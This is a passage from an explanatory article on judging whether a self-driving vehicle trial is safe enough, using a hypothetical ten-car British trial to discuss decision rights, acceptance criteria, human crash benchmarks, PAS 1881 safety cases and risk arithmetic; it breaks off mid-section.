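# Deciding whether an automated vehicle trial is safe enough to proceed

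## What an automated vehicle trial is and which decisions it requires

In an automated vehicle trial, a company tests self-driving vehicles on public roads. Developers do much of their testing on computers and closed tracks, but they eventually need real streets, with cyclists, roadworks and double-parked vans. Somebody then has to judge whether the risk to people on those streets is acceptable, and has to judge it again whenever the company changes the software, the area or the human supervision.

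Such trials are common. In California alone, companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in the year to the end of November 2025, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), a release from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Trials can also be fatal. In 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

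### Ten cars in one district

A hypothetical company wants to test ten cars in one district of a British city. The district covers about four square miles, has speed limits of up to 30 mph, and includes a hospital site with private roads. Each car drives 80 miles a day on 250 days a year, so the fleet covers 200,000 miles a year. The company releases new software about once a month. Real trials can be this small. According to Vital City's *Where's Waymo?*, New York City let Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, test eight cars with safety drivers.

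Each car has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving while switched on. An ADS steers, brakes, monitors the road and determines when to pull out, whereas cruise control only holds a speed for a human who is still driving.

Engineers build an ADS for particular conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). The ten cars' ODD is the district's streets at up to 30 mph, by day or night, without snow, ice or heavy rain. If heavy rain starts, a car is outside its ODD even if it is still on the district's streets. Either a human then takes over, or the ADS brings the car to a stable state called a minimal risk condition, which is usually a stop.

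The human in this trial is a safety driver, a trained person who watches the road and the ADS and takes over when needed. The 2023 text of the Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* for British trials requires this person to be ready to act even if the system gives no warning. It also allows the safety driver to be outside the vehicle if they can still take control, but the British Standards Institution's specification for trial safety cases applies only where the person monitoring the car is inside it. The government revised the code on 24 June 2026 to simplify and clarify the safety driver requirements, according to the update history of the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019).

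Remote assistance is a different job. Suppose a car stops behind a broken-down lorry and the ADS cannot determine whether the way round is clear. An assistant in a control room checks the car's cameras and confirms that it is, and the ADS then steers and brakes. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), which sets the rules for driving without a safety driver, limits remote assistance to advice. An assistant can help a stuck car get moving again, but nobody should rely on one to stop a moving car just before a crash.

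### Supervised trials, driverless pilots and commercial services

The ten-car operation is a supervised trial while its cars have safety drivers. If the company removes them and keeps the operation small, it becomes a driverless pilot. A commercial service sells rides or deliveries to the public as a continuing business. California's permits follow a similar sequence. Sierra Daily News reported that the state DMV's rules require a manufacturer to test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies for commercial deployment. The DMV approved these rules on 28 April 2026 (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*).

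Real operations can fit more than one of these categories. On 3 September 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in self-driving cars in London. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver must sit in the driver's seat, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the journey. A photograph in *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (Associated Press, 2026) shows one such driver with his hands ready. The service is commercial in that passengers pay a fare, but for a decision about risk it is more useful to describe it as a supervised trial, because it relies on the driver to prevent a crash.

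A trial with an empty driver's seat is still a supervised trial if a safety driver oversees the car from a control room. In Britain, a trial counts as a driverless pilot only if nobody, anywhere, controls the car or monitors it in order to intervene at once. A remote worker's role can therefore determine which rules apply.

One company may also be at several stages at once. S&P Global (2025) reported that in late 2025 Waymo was selling driverless rides in some cities while planning to begin in Minneapolis, New Orleans and Tampa with human-driven test vehicles. Whether Waymo's system is past the trial stage therefore depends on the city, and sometimes on the type of road.

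As of late 2026, the United States has both large driverless services and ongoing supervised testing. Waymo operates in 15 American cities, according to Dnistran's *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*. It has roughly 4,000 cars and reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Amazon's Zoox was starting supervised tests in Houston and San Diego in September, according to MATR's *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities* (2026). Nearly half of California's 9 million test miles were driverless, according to the California State Assembly.

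Several Chinese cities also have driverless passenger services, but Europe had none by October, according to the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The Assembly, which scrutinises the city's mayor, wrote that companies still hoped to launch in London before the year ended. A month earlier, Kersley (2026) had already reported in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* that no launch would happen in 2026. In early September, no operator had finished even the first stage of London's driverless permit process. A British driverless pilot also cannot run until the government lists its vehicle as self-driving, and Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted that in June the government had yet to list any.

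### The vocabulary of "safe enough"

Before the ten cars go out, the company needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the trial is acceptably safe in its stated setting. The argument starts from a broad claim, such as "these cars can run in this district with safety drivers without unreasonable risk", and breaks it into smaller ones, such as that safety drivers stay alert for a whole shift. Evidence for that smaller claim could include limits on hours, training records and footage from a driver-facing camera. If the company later lengthens the shifts, the claim loses its support, and so do any claims that depend on it.

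Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. For example, when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the ADS fails to brake, the safety driver nearly always intervenes in time but is occasionally too late. The chance of a late intervention is part of the residual risk. The company can reduce this risk with slower speeds or better training, but can eliminate it only by not driving the cars.

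The Department for Transport's code defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which means that the people responsible judge the remaining risk acceptable. The standard cannot be zero risk, but the definition doesn't specify how much risk is unreasonable. For driverless pilots, the Department also requires the automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

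A safety management system is the organisation's standing arrangements for finding, controlling and reviewing risks. It covers who reads the incident reports, who can ground the fleet, and when somebody rereads the safety case. A safety case that was sound in January may no longer match the trial's software, drivers and streets by June, and the company would find this out through its safety management system.

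### Seven decisions

The ten-car trial requires at least seven separate decisions: to start, to change the software, to widen the ODD, to remove the safety driver, to pause, to resume and to stop. People often speak of "approving the trial" as if these were a single decision.

The British code lets the company choose who makes these decisions. The Department for Transport holds a trial's organisers responsible for its safety and expects them to determine when they have done enough private testing to go onto public roads. In the imagined company, the chief executive accepts the residual risk, a head of safety owns the safety case and can refuse a software release, and a trial manager runs daily operations. Real companies divide these powers differently, so an outsider judging a trial can start by asking who holds each one.

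Organisations outside the company have differing power over whether a trial goes ahead. A supervised trial in Britain needs no permit, but the law requires insurance, so an insurer can block the trial by declining cover. Insurers are likely to look at the ODD, the safety driver training and the safety of the system before they agree, according to *Assuring the safety of connected and automated vehicle trials*, guidance from the British transport research company TRL. TRL also tells companies to get permission from landowners, which for the ten cars means the hospital. A local authority has less power. If it thinks a trial is unsuitable, the code encourages it to propose alternatives. The organisers of one London trial sought TfL's permission, but according to the London Assembly, TfL has no say over testing.

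The table lists the seven decisions for the ten-car trial. The middle column describes the imagined company, and the last column follows the British rules.

| Decision | Who decides inside the company | Who outside can block or force it |
|---|---|---|
| Start with safety drivers | Chief executive, after the head of safety accepts the safety case | The hospital, for its own roads; the insurer. The council can object |
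| Change the software | Head of safety, release by release | The insurer, if the change alters what it agreed to cover. In a driverless pilot, the company must notify the vehicle regulator of certain changes beforehand |
| Widen the ODD | Chief executive, on a revised safety case | The insurer and any new landowner. In a driverless pilot, the regulator; for a taxi-like service, the licensing authority of any new area |
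| Remove the safety driver | Chief executive and board | The Secretary of State for Transport; the insurer; for a taxi-like service, the local licensing authority |
| Pause | Safety driver for one car, trial manager for the fleet | Nobody can block it. A regulator can force it in a driverless pilot, and an insurer can by ending cover |
| Resume | Chief executive and head of safety together | Whoever forced the pause; the insurer |
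| Stop for good | Chief executive | Nobody can block it. In a driverless pilot, the government can force it by revoking permission |

Waymo has been through most of this list on freeways alone in about a year. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) gives the sequence. The company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. It stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, then filed a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles, and resumed in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The DMV barred its driverless cars from every freeway in California from 11 November. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its other markets, which the ban did not require.

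Waymo was able to pause on its own both times. A company representative called the first pause voluntary in a statement published in eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Resuming is harder, because somebody has to judge that the repair works. The November incursions, which by Waymo's account caused no injuries or collisions, suggest that the repair did not cover every kind of closure, though they do not prove that its evidence in July was careless. The DMV will now lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its cars detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The ban covers driverless testing as well as rides, so Waymo cannot collect that evidence on California's freeways with an empty car. It is back at an earlier stage on those roads, while its service on city streets provides more than half a million trips a week.

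Widening an ODD can require approval from more than one regulator. The DMV approved a larger California area and a new vehicle for Waymo on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's later request to the state's utilities regulator, which oversees passenger services. Waymo made that request in January 2026, and the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved it on 14 August, almost nine months after the DMV's approval. Customers see only the last step, when the service area expands. Lambert (2026) reported that in late October Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week, two of them in Southern California.

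A trial can also end without anyone deciding that it is unsafe. Waymo's testing in New York stopped when its permits expired on 31 March 2026. By contrast, its rival Cruise lost its California permits for driverless testing and for deployment after a 2023 crash.

### Why this is a judgement

The company can measure some things about its ten cars, such as how often safety drivers take over. But a small trial yields almost no direct evidence about the most important risk, death or serious injury, so the company cannot measure that risk and compare it with a limit. Roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles Americans drive. The ten cars together drive 200,000 miles a year, so they would need 500 years to cover that distance. All the test driving in California in a year comes to less than a tenth of the 100 million miles.

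Minor crashes are more common than fatal ones. Companies reported 927 crashes of automated vehicles to the federal road safety regulator in twelve months, according to the California State Assembly. But someone must decide how well a low rate of minor crashes predicts a low rate of deaths.

The system also changes while the company is measuring it. The company releases new software every month, so each version drives about 17,000 miles before the next replaces it. A clean record in March is evidence about April's version only to the extent that the two versions behave alike. The head of safety cannot assume they do, because small changes to software sometimes have large effects.

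The last difficulty, which would remain even with perfect data, is that a trial puts people at risk who haven't agreed to it. The safety drivers took the job and any passengers booked the ride, but a child crossing the road outside the hospital did neither. The code asks companies to engage with the public and publish a shortened safety case, which informs people but doesn't let them refuse. Nor can they rely on a public body to refuse for them. In London, TfL must consent before a driverless passenger service can get its permit, but it has no such power over the testing that comes first. More miles would help the company estimate how much risk it is imposing on that child, but before the cars go out it also needs to decide how much is acceptable.

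## Setting the level of acceptable risk before the evidence is read

The company with the ten cars should write down how much risk it will accept before anyone looks at its test results. Engineers call this limit an acceptance criterion. Under ISO 21448, an international vehicle safety standard, they choose a benchmark, such as national crash statistics, and derive the criterion from it. They then turn the criterion into pass or fail targets for specific tests, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains.

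The order matters because different defensible ways of counting crashes give very different answers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read descriptions of 736 crashes that American companies had reported to the federal regulator. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported at most 22% of them to the police. A manager who counts every reported crash therefore gets a rate more than four times as high as one who counts only police-reportable crashes. A manager who wants the trial to start, and picks a definition after seeing the results, will probably find the lower count more sensible.

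The limit itself can drift in the same way. Suppose the ten-car company's managers have a loose understanding that more than two late interventions by safety drivers during track testing would be too many, and the tests produce five. Somebody points out that two happened in heavy rain, which is outside the ODD. Another involved software the company has since replaced. That leaves two, so the trial goes ahead. Each exclusion may be correct, but nobody would have looked for exclusions if the tests had produced only two, and nobody looked for late interventions that the count had missed. With a written criterion, managers can still change their minds, but they have to record the change and give a reason that a reviewer can check.

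*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), written by Waymo's own safety staff, mentions the criticism that companies assemble safety cases after the fact and include only favourable information. Waymo's method was published partly to counter that criticism. Outsiders can hold the company to a published method, though published limits would give them more to hold it to.

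### Four definitions of acceptable risk

The British trial code defines safety as the **absence of unreasonable risk**, as vehicle standards usually do. One of these standards, ISO 26262, defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports that some respondents to a British call for evidence in 2025 thought the definition could be too vague to apply. United Nations and European Union rules make it more concrete by using human driving as the baseline. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) points out that only the EU rules tie that baseline to the vehicle's ODD.

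Under the British health and safety principle of **as low as reasonably practicable**, or ALARP, an organisation must adopt an available safeguard unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Slowing the ten cars to 20 mph outside the hospital would add a few seconds to each trip, so the company should probably do it even if its cars already crash less often than human drivers. A second safety driver in every car would double the wage bill for drivers, and the company might be able to show that this removes too little risk to justify the cost. The company also needs an upper limit on risk, which ALARP does not set, because a trial could have every practicable safeguard and still be too dangerous.

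**Positive risk balance** means that automated driving causes less harm than human driving would. A German government ethics commission proposed the idea in 2017, and the German car industry has since used it as its main guide, according to *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024). Philip Koopman is an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen is a law professor at the University of Miami.

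A company can apply this test separately to each level of injury. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives an example with invented figures: in a billion hours of driving, humans cause 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths. The human rates per billion hours are then 900 for any injury, 150 for severe injury or death, and 10 for death. The requirement at each level is

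k × system's rate < human rate

where k is a safety factor. If k is 2, the system must stay below 450, 75 and 5. It has to pass at all three levels, so a large fall in minor injuries cannot make up for a rise in deaths. The framework leaves out collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. A company that does this has to remove similar collisions from the human figures too, or its system will look better than it is.

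People disagree about how large the margin should be. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves that popularised the idea of deploying vehicles once they are 10% better than human drivers. They also cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate a system four to five times as safe as a human driver, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement.

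Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a careful and competent human driver as its standard. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

### Britain's draft safety principles

The Act requires the Secretary of State for Transport to publish a Statement of Safety Principles and to use it when deciding whether to authorise a self-driving vehicle. The statement must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that the roads are safer than they would be without these vehicles.

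The government's draft, published in June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), proposes a minimum standard equivalent to careful and competent drivers. The Act would allow a higher standard, but the Department argues that nobody has defined one in a measurable way and that requiring one would delay vehicles that could prevent crashes. A draft United Nations regulation, which the Department expected to take effect in early 2027 if adopted, also refers to a "competent and careful human driver".

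Several respondents to the earlier call for evidence considered the "careful and competent" standard too low for machines that do not get tired. Support for the standard was moderate in six public workshops that the Department commissioned. It rose when participants understood that "careful and competent" meant better than average, but they often found the phrase ambiguous.

The draft tries to explain what the phrase means through ten principles about behaviour. A vehicle should obey traffic law, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to road and weather conditions, and behave predictably. It should interact safely with vulnerable road users and emergency services, and drive itself only within its design limits. The sixth principle is that vehicles should improve safety for everyone and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. The tenth is that a company comparing its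 vehicle with human drivers should use data from similar places, and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

The draft contains no numerical target, such as a required percentage reduction in collisions. The Department gives three main reasons:

- British trials and pilots will be too small, at least in the short to medium term, to show with statistical confidence whether a vehicle meets a target.
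- A fair benchmark is hard to set, because risk varies by type of road and some police forces' collision records are unreliable.
- Collision figures arrive after the vehicle is on the road, too late for the decision to authorise it.

These are good reasons for not relying on a number at the start. But the alternative depends on the Department's assumption that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will also be as safe as those drivers. A vehicle could pass every behavioural test and still crash too often in situations that nobody tested. The annual monitoring that the Act requires should eventually reveal this, but only after people have been exposed to the risk.

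The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government does not appear to have published a response by early December. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the transport technology association ITS UK supported the draft but asked for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver more precisely, as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

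The principles are for authorising vehicles, so they will not bind the ten-car company during a supervised trial, but they are relevant if it plans to remove its safety drivers. Britain's driving test agency and its vehicle approval agency have developed a related set of behavioural competencies, which they intend to use first to assess commercial pilot schemes.

### Building a human benchmark

A company that chooses positive risk balance needs a human crash rate for comparison. A July 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, shows how much work finding one takes. They compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024.

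The two sets of crash records were not comparable. For most of the period, companies had to report any physical contact involving an automated vehicle, while human drivers often fail to report crashes that they should. More than half of American crashes in 2019, and about a third of those with injuries, were not reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each automated-vehicle report and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They ignored damage to the cars' expensive sensors, since even a light knock can break one. These judgments are still subjective, although at least two of the three researchers had to agree on the coding, or all three settled it in discussion.

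Researchers can also deal with missing reports by adding an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total, though the unreported crashes may differ from the minor ones that companies report. Or they can count only crashes that people rarely leave unreported, such as those that set off an airbag, but this leaves far fewer crashes to analyse.

Road type also has to match. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, so Teoh and colleagues removed freeway crashes and miles from the human figures. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile differs by a factor of about five between the safest and most dangerous types of road. The country has to match too. By the figures they cite, people in the UK drive about 2.6 times as many miles per road death as Americans, so an American benchmark would be too lenient for the ten British cars.

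After these adjustments, Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* puts Waymo's rate 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. An average from other cities may therefore be a poor forecast for a company entering a new one.

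Waymo also had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. Part of that difference may come from empty cars, which have nobody inside to injure (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A company can reduce this problem by also counting crashes severe enough to injure an occupant, whether or not anyone was in the car. Teoh and colleagues could not match the time of day or the type of vehicle, so some of the remaining gap may reflect when Waymo drives and how new its cars are.

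Even a well-matched average includes bad drivers. About 28% of fatal American crashes involve alcohol and 26% involve speeding, according to slides by Koopman (2023). The company can easily remove drunk drivers' crashes from the benchmark where the police record alcohol, but it would also have to remove the miles that drunk people drive, which nobody records.

Waymo avoids this problem with another kind of benchmark, a model of a single attentive driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"). Engineers take a dangerous situation, such as a van pulling out across the car's path, and calculate when a sober driver who was watching the van would brake or swerve. They simulate the ADS in the same situation and compare the outcomes. The Department for Transport's consultation mentions one operator's "ideal human driver", which may resemble a careful and competent driver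 under some definitions.

A company can use such a model before its cars have driven many miles, and distracted or drunk drivers do not lower the standard. But the comparison covers only how well the ADS responds to a conflict, which Favarò and colleagues distinguish from starting one. A car that often cuts across cyclists could respond better than any human to other people's mistakes and still cause too many crashes. A crash rate would include those crashes if the car had driven far enough for them to show up.

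### What a better average can hide

Koopman and Widen agree that automated vehicles should cause less harm than human drivers, but think a company has to show more than that. One reason is that a lower total of deaths can hide extra danger to a particular group. They quote the researcher Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but it does so by moving risk onto pedestrians.

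Koopman describes a more extreme thought experiment in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* In it, automated vehicles cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every remaining victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He does not expect this to happen, but he argues that a safety test such a fleet would pass must be incomplete. Milder patterns do occur. Automated vehicles have driven past stopped school buses and into floodwater, and Waymo's repeated entries into closed construction zones led to its freeway ban in California. The US government is now working on safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

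Comparing a test car with the average car can also credit the ADS with the benefit of other equipment. Suppose a new test car has automatic emergency braking and crashes 10% less often than the average car, which is older and lacks it. The same test car might crash even less often with a human driving. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, because the ADS offsets some of the safety benefit of the braking. The ten-car company can check for this by comparing its cars with similar new cars driven by people.

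Past averages may also miss faults that affect a whole fleet at once. A faulty software update or a power cut that disables traffic lights could affect hundreds of automated cars on the same day, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately.

Koopman instead proposes a set of minimum requirements. A vehicle must meet all of them, so a good result on one cannot make up for a failure on another. They include a positive risk balance, no substantial increase in risk to any identifiable group of road users, no unjustified breaches of traffic law, and no driving that would count as negligent in a human. Companies can combine this approach with statistical limits, and Waymo uses twelve criteria. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes pairing "global" criteria, which apply to a vehicle's operation as a whole, with criteria for particular scenarios. For the ten cars, one scenario criterion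 could cover pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans.

Much of Koopman's case is a prediction about what the public will accept. He told Autonomous Vehicle International that Cruise had to shut down after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, even though the company claimed its data showed a large positive risk balance. The prediction may well be right, but a defender of net risk can reply that public acceptance doesn't determine what regulators ought to do. In Goodall's example, refusing the vehicle would protect 100 pedestrians but result in the deaths of 1,000 car occupants. Koopman has a stronger argument, which is that this choice is often unnecessary because a company that has found a pattern in its crashes can usually try to fix it.

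### The cost of delay

Others argue that waiting for more safety evidence also kills people, because human drivers continue to crash in the meantime. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reported that the neurosurgeon Slotkin compared Waymo's results to those of a medical trial stopped early because the treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state highway safety offices, said that people had expected automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

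The medical comparison can also support caution. People die of cancer while researchers test a new drug, but this does not show that the drug works or excuse a careless trial. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, finds both sides of the argument compelling. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, objects to comparing automated vehicles with human drivers, because doing so accepts a standard that leaves the roads too dangerous.

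The case against delay is strongest for a system that already has a good record. In September 2026, Waymo claimed that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That is about three fewer injury crashes per million miles. If that is roughly right, keeping those cars off the road would lead to more injuries. The ten-car company can't use this argument because it doesn't yet know whether its system is safer than a human driver.

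### How much harm the ten cars could do

The company can estimate the possible harm even without knowing how safe its system is. If each of the ten cars drives 5,000 miles, which takes about three months, the total is 50,000 miles, or 0.05 million. If human drivers would have 4 injury crashes per million miles in this district (an illustrative figure), a system that drives as safely as they do would have an expected 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 injury crashes over that distance.

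The rates in the table are for the ADS and the safety driver working together. The last column assumes that crashes happen independently of one another.

| Safety of the cars | Injury crashes per million miles | Expected in 50,000 miles | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as good as human drivers | 2 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Same as human drivers | 4 | 0.2 | 82% |
| Five times worse | 20 | 1.0 | 37% |

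The company could therefore require that the trial have no more than one expected injury crash, even if the cars are five times worse than human drivers. It can meet this criterion before it knows the true crash rate by capping the trial at 50,000 miles. That is an average, so cars that bad would still have a 26% chance of two or more injury crashes, and the cap does not limit how serious each crash is. The cap also does not protect the child outside the hospital if the danger is concentrated there, so the company needs a separate criterion for pedestrians.

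Three months without an injury would be weak evidence that the cars are safe, since even the worst cars in the table have a 37% chance of achieving it.

The same arithmetic limits the safety argument against delay. Over those 50,000 miles, postponing the trial by three months would leave at most 0.2 injury crashes unprevented, even if the company's cars never crashed. Delay could do more harm only if the trial would bring forward a bigger service that turns out to be safer than human driving.

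The cap also has to apply to the whole trial. If managers renew the 50,000 miles every three months because nobody has been hurt, cars five times worse than human drivers would cause an average of four injury crashes in a year.

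## Building the safety case for a trial

Once the ten-car company has written down how much risk it will accept, it has to show in a safety case that the trial will stay within that limit. Britain has a specification for writing safety cases, PAS 1881, which is free from the British Standards Institution (BSI). A PAS, or publicly available specification, is quicker to produce than a full British Standard and has less formal standing. An insurer or landowner can still reject a safety case that fully complies with PAS 1881.

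### What PAS 1881 requires

The first edition, BSI's *Assuring the safety of automated vehicle trials and testing* (2020), set out the basic contents of a safety case. The organisation running the trial owns the safety case, and a competent and experienced person writes it or supervises its writing. It must describe the vehicles, their ODD and the route, assess the risks to everyone the trial affects, and give evidence that the safety driver can always bring the vehicle to a safe state in time. It also covers earlier tests and their pass criteria, security, insurance, and an emergency plan worked out with the emergency services. An ethics committee must approve any public trial that could affect a member of the public, and the organisation must publish a version of the safety case for the public.

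BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicles* (2022) added requirements for the safety management system that supports the safety case. The 2020 and 2022 editions both applied to all levels of automation, and the 2020 edition listed requirements for remote operators.

The current edition, BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), has a narrower scope, applying only where a safety driver or operator sits in the vehicle, monitors it continuously and can intervene immediately. It also requires the company to show both that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and that the trial presents no unreasonable risk. The 2020 edition relied mainly on ALARP and mentioned an "acceptable level" only in passing. The requirement of no unreasonable risk adds the upper limit that ALARP lacks, although the company still has to decide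 what counts as unreasonable.

BSI lists these main changes in the 2026 edition:

- The company must assess its routes and use the results in its risk assessment.
- It must document and justify changes to the base vehicle more fully.
- It must meet further requirements on insurance, on the safety management system, and on how people review and approve the safety case.
- It gets a method for deciding which incidents and near misses to deal with first.
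- It must show that the controls for overriding the ADS are robust and well designed.

The last of these probably matters most, because nearly every argument for a supervised trial relies on the safety driver taking over. That argument fails if the ADS keeps steering after the driver brakes.

### Describing the vehicle, the route and the people

The safety case for the ten cars starts with a description of the trial, because people need to understand the trial before they can look for its hazards. The company records the base vehicle, the software version, and where and how it mounted the sensors. The most useful entries are the ADS's limitations. The 2020 edition gives the examples of a vehicle that cannot reverse and one that detects obstacles in front of it but not those entering from the side. The second limitation would lead a hazard analyst to consider cyclists.

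Many trials use a fixed loop, but the ten cars may use any street in four square miles, so the company has far more road to assess. The team on one British project described by BSI walked its route, analysed past collisions, used mapping software and consulted local experts. The company could do the same for the area's busiest streets and for places such as the hospital entrance, and keep the cars off any street it hasn't yet assessed.

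The company should describe what each person in the trial does, whether inside or outside the car. If the safety driver also has to log software faults on a tablet, for instance, that task is a distraction, and the company may need a second person in the car to do it.

### Finding hazards and rating them

National Highways, which runs England's motorways and major A-roads, defines a safety risk as the combination of a hazard's likelihood and consequence. To find the hazards, a company can start from the events it most wants to avoid and work back to their causes. The team behind one trial in BSI's case studies did this, drawing on earlier hazard logs, published research, workshops and suggestions from outside organisations.

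Suppose the district includes a primary school with a zebra crossing outside. The event to avoid is a car hitting a child there. The ADS might fail to detect her behind a parked van, or detect her but wrongly predict that she will wait. The crossing might be missing from the car's map. The safety driver might be looking at a screen. Each of these causes needs a different control, and the company would miss most of the causes if it wrote down only "collision with pedestrian".

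The same trial then rated each event on a five-by-five matrix. A simple version multiplies a severity score by a likelihood score, each from 1 to 5. The scores below for the ten cars are invented.

| Event | Severity | Likelihood before controls | Rating before | Main controls | Likelihood after controls | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car hits a child at the school crossing | 5 | 3 | 15 | 15 mph limit; no driving there at the start and end of the school day; safety driver | 1 | 5 |
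| Car turns left across a cyclist | 4 | 3 | 12 | Safety driver makes the turn by hand at four junctions | 2 | 8 |
| Another driver hits the back of a car that brakes suddenly | 2 | 4 | 8 | "Self-driving vehicle" sign; software that brakes less abruptly | 3 | 6 |
| Mirror clips a parked van | 1 | 5 | 5 | None | 5 | 5 |

With the controls in place, a child's possible death and a scratched mirror both have a rating of 5. Multiplying the scores can give silly results because they only put events in order, and a severity of 5 is not five times as bad as a severity of 1. The company can guard against this by sending every event with a severity of 5 to the chief executive, whatever its final rating.

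A risk matrix also makes it easy to overstate how much a control reduces risk. An assessor can lower the likelihood of hitting a child from 3 to 1 just by typing a new number, so the rest of the safety case has to justify the change.

### Choosing controls for the school crossing

The company can test a proposed control with some arithmetic before it goes near a track. Suppose parked vans hide a child until the car is 15 metres away. The distance the car needs to stop is

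v × t + v² / 2a

where v is its speed, t is the delay before it brakes, and a is how hard it brakes. The table assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared, a delay of half a second for the ADS, and a delay of 1.5 seconds for a safety driver, who first has to notice that the ADS isn't braking. Whether real safety drivers are that quick is a question for evidence.

| Speed | ADS stops in | Safety driver stops in |
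|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 22 metres | 35 metres |
| 20 mph | 11 metres | 20 metres |
| 15 mph | 7 metres | 14 metres |

At 30 mph, neither the ADS nor the safety driver can stop in time. At 20 mph the ADS can, but if it fails to detect the child, the car will still hit her at about 17 mph, even with the safety driver braking hard. At 15 mph the safety driver can also stop in time, but with only about a metre to spare.

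The arithmetic shows that a 20 mph limit and a safety driver don't work together as controls, though the combination might have looked sensible in the matrix. Lowering the limit to 15 mph would sacrifice little, so under ALARP the company should do it.

### Writing out one branch of the argument

A safety case needs claims, evidence, and an argument that connects them. If the claim is "the safety driver can always override the ADS" and the evidence is the results of 50 override tests, the argument explains why those tests are good enough to support the claim. Companies often leave out the argument because the link seems obvious to the people who ran the tests.

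Goal structuring notation (GSN) is a way of drawing a safety case as a diagram. Claims, called goals, go in rectangles. Strategies, which explain how a goal breaks down into smaller ones, go in parallelograms. Evidence goes in circles at the bottom. Other shapes hold the context and assumptions, and a small diamond marks a goal that nobody has supported yet.

A company can base the top of its diagram on the reusable patterns in the University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). Their top goal is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The patterns split this goal into safety inside the system's defined operating context and safety outside it, so a company has to argue about both. For the ten cars, the first part covers a dry morning at the school crossing,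 and the second covers a sudden downpour.

The obvious goal for the crossing is "the car will not injure a pedestrian", but no amount of evidence could prove that. The company needs a goal it can support. Written as a list, with invented evidence, the branch might look like this:

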